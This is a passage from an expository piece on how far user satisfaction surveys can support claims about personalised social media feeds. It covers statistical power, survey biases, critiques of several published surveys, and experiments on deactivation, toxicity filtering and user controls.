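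A study with 50 people per group has only about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is 0.05 SD. To be significant, the estimate has to be at least 0.39 SD in either direction, nearly eight times the size of the true effect, and about a quarter of significant results will be in the wrong direction. If journals and newspapers mostly report significant findings, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

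The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fill in the Blank Leads to More Citations* (2022) gives an example from research on academic citations. An experiment with 347 papers in each group had 15% power to detect a difference of one citation. One report from the research put the benefit at 43% and another at 12%, and the article suggests that low power may explain the difference.

Percentages from a small sample become even less reliable when the sample is divided into groups. *The User Experience of Personalized Content*, by Mejtoft, Lindmark and colleagues, reports a pilot survey with 22 responses, in which 75% of Netflix users were unhappy with the choice and content, while 72% of Spotify users were happy. These percentages would fit 3 of 4 Netflix users and 13 of 18 Spotify users. If those were the counts, one Netflix user changing their answer would move the Netflix figure by 25 points, and a gap in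 satisfaction at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two services satisfied people equally.

### Harms that a small sample misses

Suppose the feed seriously harms 1 user in 100, for example by showing a stream of diet videos to people with eating disorders. A random sample of 100 users has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of the harmed users. A survey would need about 300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

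As a rule of thumb, if nobody in a sample of *n* people reports a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 100 people, that is 3%, so on an app with 10 million users, about 300,000 people could be suffering a harm that nobody in the survey reported.

Even if the sample includes someone who has been harmed, the satisfaction rate will barely change. That person may also say they are satisfied, or be too unwell to answer. To study a rare harm, researchers should look for people at risk of it and ask them about it directly.

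Less extreme differences between users can disappear in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. In a sample of 100, that tenth is ten people, far too few to study separately.

### What platforms found with very large samples

Facebook's internal experiments show that changing the ranking may have little effect on user satisfaction. Many of the results come from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), two Harvard centres then created FBarchive, a curated collection of these documents. Journalists also published some of them. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists one called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". A holdout is a group of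 users a company keeps on an older version of its product for comparison.

If 40 people in a sample of 100 were already at the highest level of satisfaction, the 0.5% rise that followed the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" would increase that number from 40 to 40.2.

Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about the new ranking, comparing users who had it with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. The survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 SD if the two groups were the same size, or about 0.03 SD if only a tenth of respondents were in the holdout. Either way, the result is much stronger evidence against a sizeable average effect than any survey of a few hundred people could provide.

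Other large tests found non-significant or barely significant changes in how satisfied people were with the feed and how relevant they found it. A 2020 document described sentiment measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

Employees with access to all this evidence still disagreed about what it meant. Cameron and colleagues describe a 2018 presentation in which one employee asked, "Is Ranking Good?" and answered, "Probably." The employee noted that people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off, but argued that ranking also encourages people to collect friends they care little about. Others disagreed in the comments.

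Very large samples can also mislead. Pew Research Center, discussing a Facebook experiment on emotions, pointed out that such samples can make trivial differences statistically significant. With five million people per group, a company could reliably detect a difference of 0.002 SD, but detecting a difference doesn't show whether it matters. A small survey would not detect a 0.5% rise in the number of very satisfied users, but if 400 million people were very satisfied to begin with, that rise would mean two million more.

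The 2018 survey compared two rankings, so an average of zero also doesn't show that Facebook itself has no effect on well-being. A bigger change may have a bigger effect. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, internal documents described people feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely after a week off Facebook.

Given these results, if a survey of 100 people finds that a small change in ranking raised satisfaction by 25 points, chance or an unusual group of participants is a more likely explanation than a real effect of that size. A finding of no change is almost no evidence either way, because a survey that small would have missed every effect that Facebook found.

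### Which claim the answers can carry

The 72 satisfied users in the example support some claims better than others.

| Claim | What else the researcher would need |
|---|---|
| 72 of the 100 people who answered said they were satisfied | Nothing |
| About 72% of the people invited are satisfied | Evidence that the other 900 are similar |
| About 72% of the app's users are satisfied | The same, and a random sample of users to invite |
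| Users prefer this feed to a chronological one | Experience of both feeds, and a way to compare them |
| The feed is varied | A record of what the app showed them |
| The algorithm has not narrowed the feed | The same record, and an estimate of what they would otherwise have seen |
| The feed does no harm | Measures of harm, a comparison group and enough people to detect rare cases |

The news report started from the first claim and drew a conclusion about the sixth.

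Facebook made a similar distinction in the annotated versions of internal slides about Instagram and teenagers' mental health that it published when the research became embarrassing. In one annotation, Facebook wrote that the research was designed to understand users' perceptions, not to measure how common problems were or to test what caused them. It added that this was "contrary to the objectives stated in this slide". In an annotation to another set of slides, it described the method as "not fit to provide statistical estimates" of the link between Instagram and mental health.

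Facebook had an obvious interest in playing down the findings, and the objectives on the original slide were evidently more ambitious. But a survey of perceptions can't establish that Instagram causes depression. It also can't establish that Instagram is safe, even if teenagers say they enjoy it.

### Four published surveys

Four surveys published in 2026 show how these questions apply in practice. In *Examining the Impact of User Interaction Behavior*, a conference paper published by Atlantis Press, Chen studied how people in China use buttons such as "like". Two papers come from the 2026 European Conference on Social Media. Tuncay's *Artificial Intelligence in Social Media* reports a survey of students about algorithms and control, and Khan and Webb's *I Want to Hear Things From the Other Side* reports what people said when asked about Instagram Reels. In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter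 bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu surveyed Romanian Facebook users before an election with a questionnaire they named Bubblemetrix.

| Study | Who answered | Recruitment | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 357 people aged 18 to 45, about 70% of them 25 or under | Convenience sample from the survey site WenJuanXing | How often they liked, saved and shared posts, clicked "uninterested" and saw two false claims |
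| Tuncay | 750 Turkish undergraduates in 19 countries | University emails, social media and snowball sampling | 37 items on personalisation, habits, misinformation and control |
| Opariuc-Dan and colleagues | 451 people, two-thirds of them women | Links shared online and snowball sampling | 32 statements on awareness of algorithms, variety of sources, like-minded content and engagement |
| Khan and Webb | 73 UK users of short-video apps, 52 of whom mainly used Reels | Online survey, then interviews with ten heavy Reels users | Relevance, variety, transparency and control |

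None of the four studies recorded what people's feeds contained, so they can't measure filter bubbles directly. Three of them rely largely on correlations between answers to the same questionnaire.

### Correlations between answers

Two sets of answers can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Someone who spends five hours a day on an app will probably press more buttons and see more of almost any kind of post than someone who spends ten minutes. People also differ in how readily they agree with statements. Two otherwise unrelated scales will have a correlation of 0.30 if this tendency to agree accounts for 30% of the variance in each.

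In Chen's survey, people who liked, saved and shared more posts also reported seeing more "homogeneous content", with a correlation of 0.68. Chen concludes that these actions lead the algorithm to recommend more of the same. Chen lists the small sample as a limitation, but it isn't the main problem. With 357 people, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.62 to 0.73, so the answers are almost certainly related in the group that Chen sampled.

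The main problem is that the questions about homogeneous content were closer to a measure of exposure to misinformation. Chen asked how often people saw news reports claiming that global warming is fake and that traditional Chinese medicine heals all diseases. Someone whose feed showed only football would never see either claim and would get the lowest possible score for homogeneity, while someone with a varied feed that included both would get a high score. Heavy use could explain why people who press "like" more often see more misinformation.

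Chen also found a correlation of −0.54 between using the "uninterested" button and seeing the two claims, and concludes that the button reduces such content. But according to the methods section, answers about this button were reverse-scored, so a high score would mean rare use. The correlation would then mean that people who used the button more saw the claims more often, the opposite of Chen's conclusion. This would fit the idea that heavy users do more of everything. Either the description of the scoring or the conclusion must be wrong.

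The survey can support the conclusion that respondents who said they liked and shared posts more often also said they saw these two claims more often. To find out whether liking posts narrows a feed, a researcher would need something like an audit of test accounts with different liking habits.

Tuncay reports an even stronger correlation. Students who saw more personalisation in their feeds felt less aware and in control, with a correlation of −0.875. Tuncay calls this the "engagement–agency paradox". But random error in people's answers normally weakens a correlation, and researchers can estimate what it would be without that error:

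corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

The reliabilities, which indicate how consistently people answered the items in each scale, were 0.95 and 0.89. Correcting for them gives a correlation of about −0.95, so the two scales measure almost the same thing. "The algorithm runs my feed" and "I don't run my feed" may be the same opinion, in which case there is no paradox to explain.

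Some of the published figures also need correcting. Students gave answers from 1 to 5, but the lowest scores are 0 on two of the four scales and 0.74 on another, which is impossible if the scores are averages of those answers. The paper's main recommendation for teaching relies on a positive correlation between the overall score and control, but its table gives that correlation as −0.215.

Tuncay notes that the survey's design can't establish causes, yet attributes students' lack of control to the way platforms work. One argument for this is that 98% of students recognised AI's influence on their social media, with little difference between countries. But similar answers aren't surprising, because all the students were Turkish undergraduates whom Tuncay recruited through similar channels. The survey is reasonable evidence that many such students believe algorithms shape their feeds and feel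 unable to do much about it. The correlations need to be checked against the original data before anyone relies on them.

### People who agree with everything

The abstract of the Bubblemetrix survey describes the largest group of users as young people who know a lot about algorithms but still show strong confirmation bias, meaning they prefer content that supports what they already believe. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues conclude that knowing about algorithms doesn't protect people from filter bubbles.

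Their results don't match this description. They used a statistical method to sort respondents into three groups of about 52%, 41% and 7% of the sample. Only one group scored high on both awareness and confirmation bias, and it was also almost 2 SD above average on engagement. The other two were close to average or a little below on engagement. A group containing half the sample can't be that far above average unless everyone else is far below, so the group in the headline must be the smallest, with about 33 people. The largest group was older and scored slightly below average on confirmation bias.

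Those 33 people also gave oddly uniform answers. Their average scores convert to about 38 out of 40 on all four original scales, which means they answered "completely true", or close to it, for almost every statement, whether it was about awareness, variety of sources, like-minded content or engagement. Some people may really hold all these views. But if the researchers scored every statement in the same direction, this group would also include anyone who ticked the last box all the way down the page. Researchers can check for this by including pairs of opposite statements or by recording how quickly people answer.

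A habit of agreeing could also explain why people who reported more varied sources reported more like-minded content, with a correlation of 0.29. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues suggest that platforms may create an "illusion of diversity", in which many outlets offer the same view. Testing this would require a record of the outlets and views each person saw. Awareness of algorithms also correlated with reports of like-minded content, at 0.38. This might be because awareness doesn't protect people from filter bubbles, or because people who have heard of filter bubbles are more willing to say they are in one.

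The researchers report that only 451 of the 6,625 people who opened the questionnaire finished it (6.8%), and warn that those who finished may be unusual. They also acknowledge that people's perceptions may differ from their logged exposure, and recommend combining the two. But they argue that these limits don't undermine the policy implications, which include using Bubblemetrix to help regulators identify vulnerable users. The survey doesn't yet support that use, though it does show that some people report both knowing how feeds work and seeing mostly agreeable opinions.

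### What small studies do well

Showing that something exists takes much less evidence than showing how common it is. In Khan and Webb's survey, 40 of the 52 Reels users said the suggested content was usually relevant to their interests, and 30 said they saw only content that matched their views, so at least 18 must have said both. This shows that a user can find her feed relevant and still feel that it is one-sided. A platform that asks only about relevance or satisfaction will not find out whether users feel their feeds are one-sided.

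The same figures are weak evidence of how many Reels users feel this way. Even if the 52 were a random sample, the 95% interval for 30 out of 52 would run from about 44% to 70%, so the true share could be less than half. The interval for the 44 people who wanted more diverse viewpoints is narrower, from 72% to 92%, but it is easy to agree with that statement, and some of the 44 might scroll past those viewpoints if Instagram showed them.

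Small studies are also good at finding common problems. If 30% of users have a problem, ten interviews have a 97% chance of including at least one user who has it. If 10% have it, the chance is 65%, and if 1% do, it is about 10%. Ten interviews can't show which of these percentages is right, but they can identify problems to count in a larger study.

Khan and Webb's interviews produced several leads for further research. One person had started to see only vegan food, but would have been happy to watch people cook other things. Another said that clicking on something just because it stood out brought a stream of similar videos. This person eventually left for YouTube "just to have some variety". Instagram's logs would record the click and the end of the session, but not why the person clicked or left. A researcher could use test accounts to measure how much a single click changes a feed.

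Interviews can also reveal what people believe about their feeds. One participant wanted to know how Instagram chose content because they did not want the choice based on their skin colour or income. Whether or not Instagram does this, the worry could affect how much someone trusts it, and a researcher who had not heard it might not think to ask about it. Another participant was torn about learning how Instagram had profiled them, since it might make them anxious and spoil the fun. In the survey, 48 of the 52 Reels users said they wanted more transparency, but that question would not have picked up this reservation.

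A small study is often the best way to test a questionnaire before sending it to thousands of people. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues tried theirs on 54 people, refined several items, and dropped a scale on "echo chamber exposure" because people's answers to its items were not consistent with each other. They also noticed that people with IT training may understand the word "algorithm" differently from others.

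The researcher with the video app could have done something similar by asking ten users what they took "satisfied with your feed" to mean. If three had been thinking about the number of adverts and two about how fast the videos loaded, she would have known to rewrite the question before sending it to the other 990.

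## What user satisfaction says about harm and benefit

Suppose a survey has none of the small survey's faults. Its sample of an app's users is random, nearly everyone invited answers, and 72% say they are satisfied with their personalised feed. That is good evidence that most users like the feed. It is harder to establish whether the feed is good for them or for anyone else, although there is a serious argument that users' judgement should nearly settle the question.

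### The case for taking users at their word

Much of what people get from a feed is visible only to them. A researcher can record that a woman spent 40 seconds on a video of her sister's baby, but not how much it meant to her. John Stuart Mill made the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who overrule them about their own lives will often be wrong. For example, a user whose feed filled up with gardening posts may simply care more about gardening than about local politics. On this view, paternalism, or restricting someone's choices for her own good, needs much stronger evidence than a suspicion that she is mistaken.

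Users also have a good reason to want a feed that selects posts. Someone who follows 400 accounts that each post three times a day has 1,200 new posts to read, which would take more than three hours at ten seconds each. If she has 20 minutes, she can read 120 of them, and a chronological feed would give her the newest 120, whatever they were. Cunningham and colleagues report that when several platforms kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, those users came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years.

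People also value access highly. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked US Facebook users in 2018 how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplied by 172 million US users, the mean implies a benefit of about $31 billion every four weeks. An economist who takes people's choices at face value would call that enormous, though it is the value of Facebook as a whole rather than of its ranking.

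Mill's argument applies only to choices that mainly affect the person making them, and it is weaker the less that person knows about the options.

### Posts that users never saw

If a feed never shows a user an advert for a job that would have suited her, she will not notice the omission, so it will not lower her rating of the feed.

People can fail to notice quite large omissions from their feeds. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide nearly all toxic posts and comments from some users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the comparison group saw. When asked how much their experience of social media had changed, the two groups gave almost the same answers, differing by 0.03 points on a five-point scale (95% interval roughly −0.23 to 0.17).

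The extension also hid random posts from about half the comparison group, so this isn't a clean test of whether people notice missing posts. Still, a satisfaction survey probably would not have detected the change, even though the filter affected people in other ways.

An omission from a feed matters to a user only if she would have valued what was missing, and the way to find out is to show it to her and ask. That means comparing feeds rather than relying on her rating of the one she has. Defenders of satisfaction surveys can fairly reply that the same is true of every choice. Someone who reads one newspaper doesn't know what was in the others, and nobody concludes that her opinion of it is worthless.

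### Habit and self-control

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how people can spend a long time on a platform and get little from it, even if the platform is trying to make them happy. They give the example of a guest who finishes a bowl of crisps but hopes the host won't refill it. Their model gives each user an impulsive self, which reacts to the post in front of it, and a planning self, which weighs up the whole visit. They treat the planning self's preferences as the user's real ones.

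The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the planner, for as long as she is still interested
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time a post takes
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the planner wants another
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one automatically

A visit has two stages. At first the planner is interested, and she gains *v* − *W* from each post. This stage lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until a post fails to hook her. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So

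net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the planner doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The user then wants ten posts on average and gains 5 from them. The table shows the effect of making posts more "moreish", which means raising *p* alone.

| Chance that a post hooks her | Unwanted posts | Length of visit | Net benefit |
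|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if she opened the app | 0 | Would be −4, so she stays away |

A platform that could see only the length of visits would keep raising *p*, and would appear to be very successful, until the user got nothing from her visits. If it then raised *p* any further, she would quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most active.

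Longer visits can also reflect a greater benefit to the user. If better posts raised *q* to about 0.93 and none of them hooked her, she would again stay for 14 posts, but her net benefit would be 7 instead of 1. Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping posts may also be worth more. If *v* rose by 0.04 for every 0.1 rise in *p*, the user would be best off at a *p* of 0.5, with a net benefit of 6.

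The model gives a reason not to rely on engagement, and in principle a platform could avoid the problem by asking the planner instead. But "Are you satisfied?" is too blunt a question, because everyone who still opens the app gets some benefit from it. At a *p* of 0.8, a user could truthfully say she is satisfied, even though she would gain five times as much if the posts were easier to put down.

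Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly predict how much they will get from a visit. Real users often don't, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021). In their randomised experiment, temporary payments for using social media less still reduced use after the payments ended, which suggests that use is a habit. People who could limit their own future screen time cut it substantially, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. Participants paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their problems with self-control, so they could not fully report those problems in a survey.

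In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use. The figure depends on both the experiment and the economic model they fitted to it.

People who believe in user autonomy can accept all of this, because those who limit their own screen time are acting on their own judgement, and the brief recommends policies that help users follow their own long-run preferences. It remains unclear why those preferences should always override what users want in the moment. An evening spent laughing at videos can still have value even if the user disapproves the next morning of having stayed up late.

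### What happens when people quit

Paying people to leave a platform lets them experience life without it. In the 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 61% of the 2,743 participants would accept less than $102 to give up Facebook for four weeks. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to do it. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 SD, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th if well-being follows a bell curve. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks later, the group that quit reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group did.

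Yet after four weeks without Facebook, they still wanted a lot of money to stay away for another four. The price they asked had fallen by at most 14%. Either Facebook gives people something that questions about happiness don't measure, or a month off is too short to correct their mistakes about it. Their scores on a measure of news knowledge also fell by 0.19 SD, and a person might reasonably accept being slightly less cheerful in return for knowing what is going on. Allcott and colleagues don't decide whether well-being or the price people ask is the better measure. They cite research showing that people want things other than happiness, and other research showing that the prices people name are easy to manipulate.

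A much larger experiment before the 2020 US election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid some to stay off for six weeks and the rest for one. Staying off Facebook for the longer period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions.

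Phone records suggest why the effects were small. Other apps took up most of the time that people saved on Facebook and all of the time they saved on Instagram. The experiment therefore mostly compared these platforms with other apps rather than with offline activities.

So people can value a platform highly and still be a little happier without it. The evidence doesn't show that personalisation causes this, because participants gave up their friends' posts and groups along with the ranking. It also leaves out the people who valued the platforms most, since they would have refused the payments.

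### Apps that people use but would rather nobody had

Each person in these experiments left while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked how people's valuations would change if everyone left together. More than 1,000 US college students named prices for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They knew the researchers might later make a randomly chosen offer and carry it out only if it fitted their answers, so exaggerating could make them miss a deal they wanted.

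The students first put a price on giving up the app alone. They then priced giving it up assuming that the other participants at their university would also be asked to give it up. Finally, they priced an arrangement in which all the participants at their university, themselves included, would stop using it. The figures in the table come from the researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

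| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for stopping alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others got the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to stop | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to stop | 60% | 46% |
| Share of nonusers who would pay for everyone to stop | 83% | 56% |
| Share of users who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

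On average, a TikTok user would want $55 to leave by herself but would pay $24 for everybody to leave. If we can add these averages, a month without TikTok is $79 worse for her when she is the only one without it than when nobody has it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who would rather the app did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a non-social app.

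A satisfaction question is closest to the first row of the table, because it measures how users feel about the app while everyone else is on it. A student can be glad to have Instagram, given that her friends use it, and still wish that none of them did.

It is uncertain how many users feel trapped, and how strongly. By the price measure, 60% of TikTok users would rather everyone stopped, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. The questions differ, since a month's break on one campus is a smaller change than abolishing an app, but the 27-point gap makes it hard to say whether most TikTok users feel trapped. The average for Instagram is only $6. College students may also fear missing out more than older people do. Some members of the team have an interest in the result, which they disclose, because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time away from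 social media together.

The evidence for the trap consists of users' own preferences, so it doesn't justify ignoring them. It does suggest that individual choices can produce an outcome many users dislike, and that groups might welcome a way to cut down together. A ban would override the preferences of the many students who want the apps, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense. They also suspect that ranking and notifications play on the fear of missing out, but their experiment didn't vary either one.

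### Costs to other people

A survey of users leaves out the nonusers in the table, most of whom would pay to have the apps switched off around them. It also gives little weight to the person targeted by a cruel post that a thousand others enjoyed. Mill did not intend his argument to cover these cases.

Some harms affect many more people. If ranking promotes hostile posts, people may write more of them, and even readers with chronological feeds will see the change. A feed built from users' stated wishes might please them but show them fewer posts from their political opponents, as the Twitter audit suggested. Users would be satisfied in both cases, and any damage would be to public debate.

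But effects on others can be good as well as bad, and it isn't always clear which are larger. In the 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook became less informed about the news. They also became less polarized, by 0.16 SD on an index that included their views on policy. Whether this benefited their fellow citizens depends on how much value we place on voters being informed compared with their being less polarized.

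### Users who have already left

The Angus Reid Institute (2026), a Canadian polling organisation, let survey respondents say that they had used an app in the past but no longer do. It then asked whether they love, like, dislike or hate each app, but only for the apps they still use. This is a sensible way to learn what current users think, but it misses the opinions of people who left because they disliked the app.

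In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user whose visits would have a net benefit of −4 no longer opens the app, so a survey of its users would miss her entirely. Real people are slower to leave, particularly if their friends stay, but time away from a platform can be enough to make some of them quit. Nine weeks after the 2018 experiment ended, 5% of the people the researchers had paid to leave Facebook still had deactivated accounts.

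A better survey would ask former users the same questions about their last month on the app, and ask why they left. Their answers would also need careful interpretation, because some people leave out of boredom or because their friends left, and someone who has quit may remember the app as worse than it was.

### Hiding toxic posts

The toxicity experiment is a reason not to assume that outsiders could improve a feed by removing what is obviously bad in it.

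Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues enrolled 1,394 people in two waves, one during the 2024 US election campaign and one in 2025. For 60% of them, the extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. For half of this group, it also hid posts that portrayed opponents as less than human. The extension hid nothing for another 20% of participants and random content for the remaining 20%. The analysis covers the 664 people who used the extension and completed a survey after six weeks.

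Hiding toxic content made people's mental health worse. An index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control groups, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no detectable effect, so disruption to the feed is an unlikely cause.

The researchers think the filter removed social contact along with hostility. A furious post from a friend is unpleasant, but the reader also learns from it what her friend cares about. People with the filter became 0.34 SD lonelier. The increase was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people they knew, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics rather than friends. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than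 for the main result. The loneliness figure comes from 342 survey responses, two per person, and it falls to 0.21 SD when the researchers add later answers from the first wave. They also couldn't randomise who had friends in their feeds.

The main result is worth taking seriously because the researchers registered the symptom scales in advance as their primary outcome, and a result this strong would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the effect is surprisingly large. It exceeds the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether in either deactivation experiment, even though people seem hardly to have noticed the filter. More than half of those who enrolled are missing from the analysis, though dropout was no higher in one group than another. Stray and colleagues, who pushed toxic posts down instead of hiding them, found no effect on well-being. Another experiment of the same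 kind is needed before anyone bases policy on this one.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't want platforms to stop moderating. They measured only the effects on viewers, on desktop computers and over a period of weeks, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful posts can reduce hate crime. They suggest platforms could put a warning over a toxic post and let the user decide whether to read it.

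### Asking about specific bad experiences

Surveys are much better for detecting particular harms than for measuring a feed's overall effect on a user. Meta ran a survey programme called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), which Cunningham and colleagues describe using internal documents. It asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying, nudity, misinformation or impersonation in the past seven days.

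To answer a question like this, users only have to recall one recent event, not make an overall judgement. Users are also better than software at identifying harassment. The same words can be a joke from a friend or a threat from a former partner, and a classifier given only the message can't tell them apart.

Answers to these narrow questions also change more readily when the product changes. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that its recent changes had reduced the severity of the bullying people reported but not how often they reported it, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown. One platform summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but raising general well-being is quite difficult.

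Outsiders can run such surveys without a platform's help. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, drew on a nationally representative sample of 1,965 people. It asked whether they had been personally affected in a negative way, seen content they thought was bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt connected to others. Measuring good and bad experiences separately is sensible because a platform can score high on both. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, a report on later results, found that more than one in five X users had witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively in the past 28 days. Follow-up questions covered the topic and impact of these experiences.

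The Neely Center's 28-day figures can't be compared directly with Meta's seven-day ones. If every user has a 5% chance of a bad experience each week, independently of other weeks, about 19% will have at least one in four weeks. If the same 5% of users have one every week, the four-week figure is still 5%. To tell whether bad experiences are spread across many users or concentrated among a few who are persistently harassed, a survey would have to ask users how often they had them.

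These figures can also be distorted when people leave a platform. Designing Tomorrow's *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices*, a newsletter page that collects the results, reports that by January 2025 social media use was decreasing while bad experiences were mostly steady. If people with bad experiences are more likely to leave, the rate could stay steady even as a platform gets worse. The Neely Center can check this better than most because it surveyed a panel of US adults repeatedly from early 2023 to early 2025 and can look up what people reported before they left a platform.

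Even a good survey of experiences can miss harms and benefits. Someone who believes a false story won't report seeing misinformation, and someone upset by news from a war zone may still be glad to have read it. A report of bullying also doesn't show that the feed's ranking played a part, because establishing that takes a randomised experiment.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The table covers claims about harm and benefit, and assumes that the satisfaction survey is large and representative and has a high response rate.

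| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the satisfaction survey adds |
|---|---|---|
| Most users like their feed | The satisfaction survey | Enough on its own |
| The feed improves users' lives | Random assignment to this feed or an alternative, then measures of well-being | One outcome to compare between the groups |
| Users spend longer on it than they want to | Whether they choose to limit their own future use | Little, since a visit can be worthwhile and still too long |
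| Users would rather nobody had the app | Questions or paid choices about everyone stopping together | Nothing, since it takes other people's use for granted |
| The app harms people who don't use it | Measures of how those people are affected | Nothing |
| Bullying is common on the app | Reports of recent experiences, including from people who have left | Little, since bullied users may still like the app |
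| A new ranking has reduced bullying | The same reports, compared across randomly assigned rankings | Little |
| Hiding a type of post is good for users | A randomised experiment that measures how users are, not just how many posts it hid | Little, since users may not notice |

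## Testing a remedy: user controls, added variety and chronological feeds

In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse, even though it seems like an obvious improvement. Other remedies for narrow feeds also need testing before platforms adopt them. The main ones are giving users more control, adding variety automatically, and offering a feed that doesn't depend on predictions about the user.

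### Letting users correct the feed

The argument for user controls is that people can say what they want more accurately than a model can infer it from their clicks. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested a news recommender that showed people what it had inferred about them and let them change those inferences. They recruited 102 US voters in late 2021 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Everyone voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half also had two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as guns or taxes, one to set how liberal or conservative the articles were and the other to set how many appeared.

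How well an article matched the user's stated interests and politics determined 60% of its score, and its predicted chance of an upvote determined the other 40%. The sliders therefore influenced the score more than most platforms would allow.

The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance of the recommended articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. The sliders had opposite effects on different people.

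| Recommendations at the start | Change in extremeness with sliders, compared with voting alone |
|---|---|
| Least extreme third of users | +0.28 |
| Middle third | −0.31 |
| Most extreme third | −0.39 |

People who started with extreme articles used the sliders to move towards the centre, while people who started with moderate ones tended to move away from it. The evidence is fairly weak, because each third of the participants contained about 34 people across both groups, and none of the three differences meets the researchers' stricter threshold for testing several measures.

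Political variety, measured as entropy across five political positions on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them. Recommendations can become both more moderate and less varied. If half of a user's articles are strongly liberal and half are neutral, and she makes them all neutral, extremeness falls from 1 to 0 and entropy falls from 0.43 to 0. People with the sliders also said they enjoyed the system less, possibly because it took more effort.

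Liu and colleagues conclude that transparency helped users realise they were in a filter bubble, but the evidence for this comes from the group without sliders. At the end of the session, both groups agreed to a similar extent that they had seen diverse political views, although the group with sliders had repeatedly visited a page showing the system's profile of them. The researchers then showed the group without sliders a chart of the political positions of the articles they had seen, and their agreement dropped substantially. Some may have changed their answer because being asked twice suggested that the first answer was wrong. Still, a chart of past exposure is easy to produce, and it seems to have corrected a mistake that users with sliders continued to make.

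### Feeds built to order

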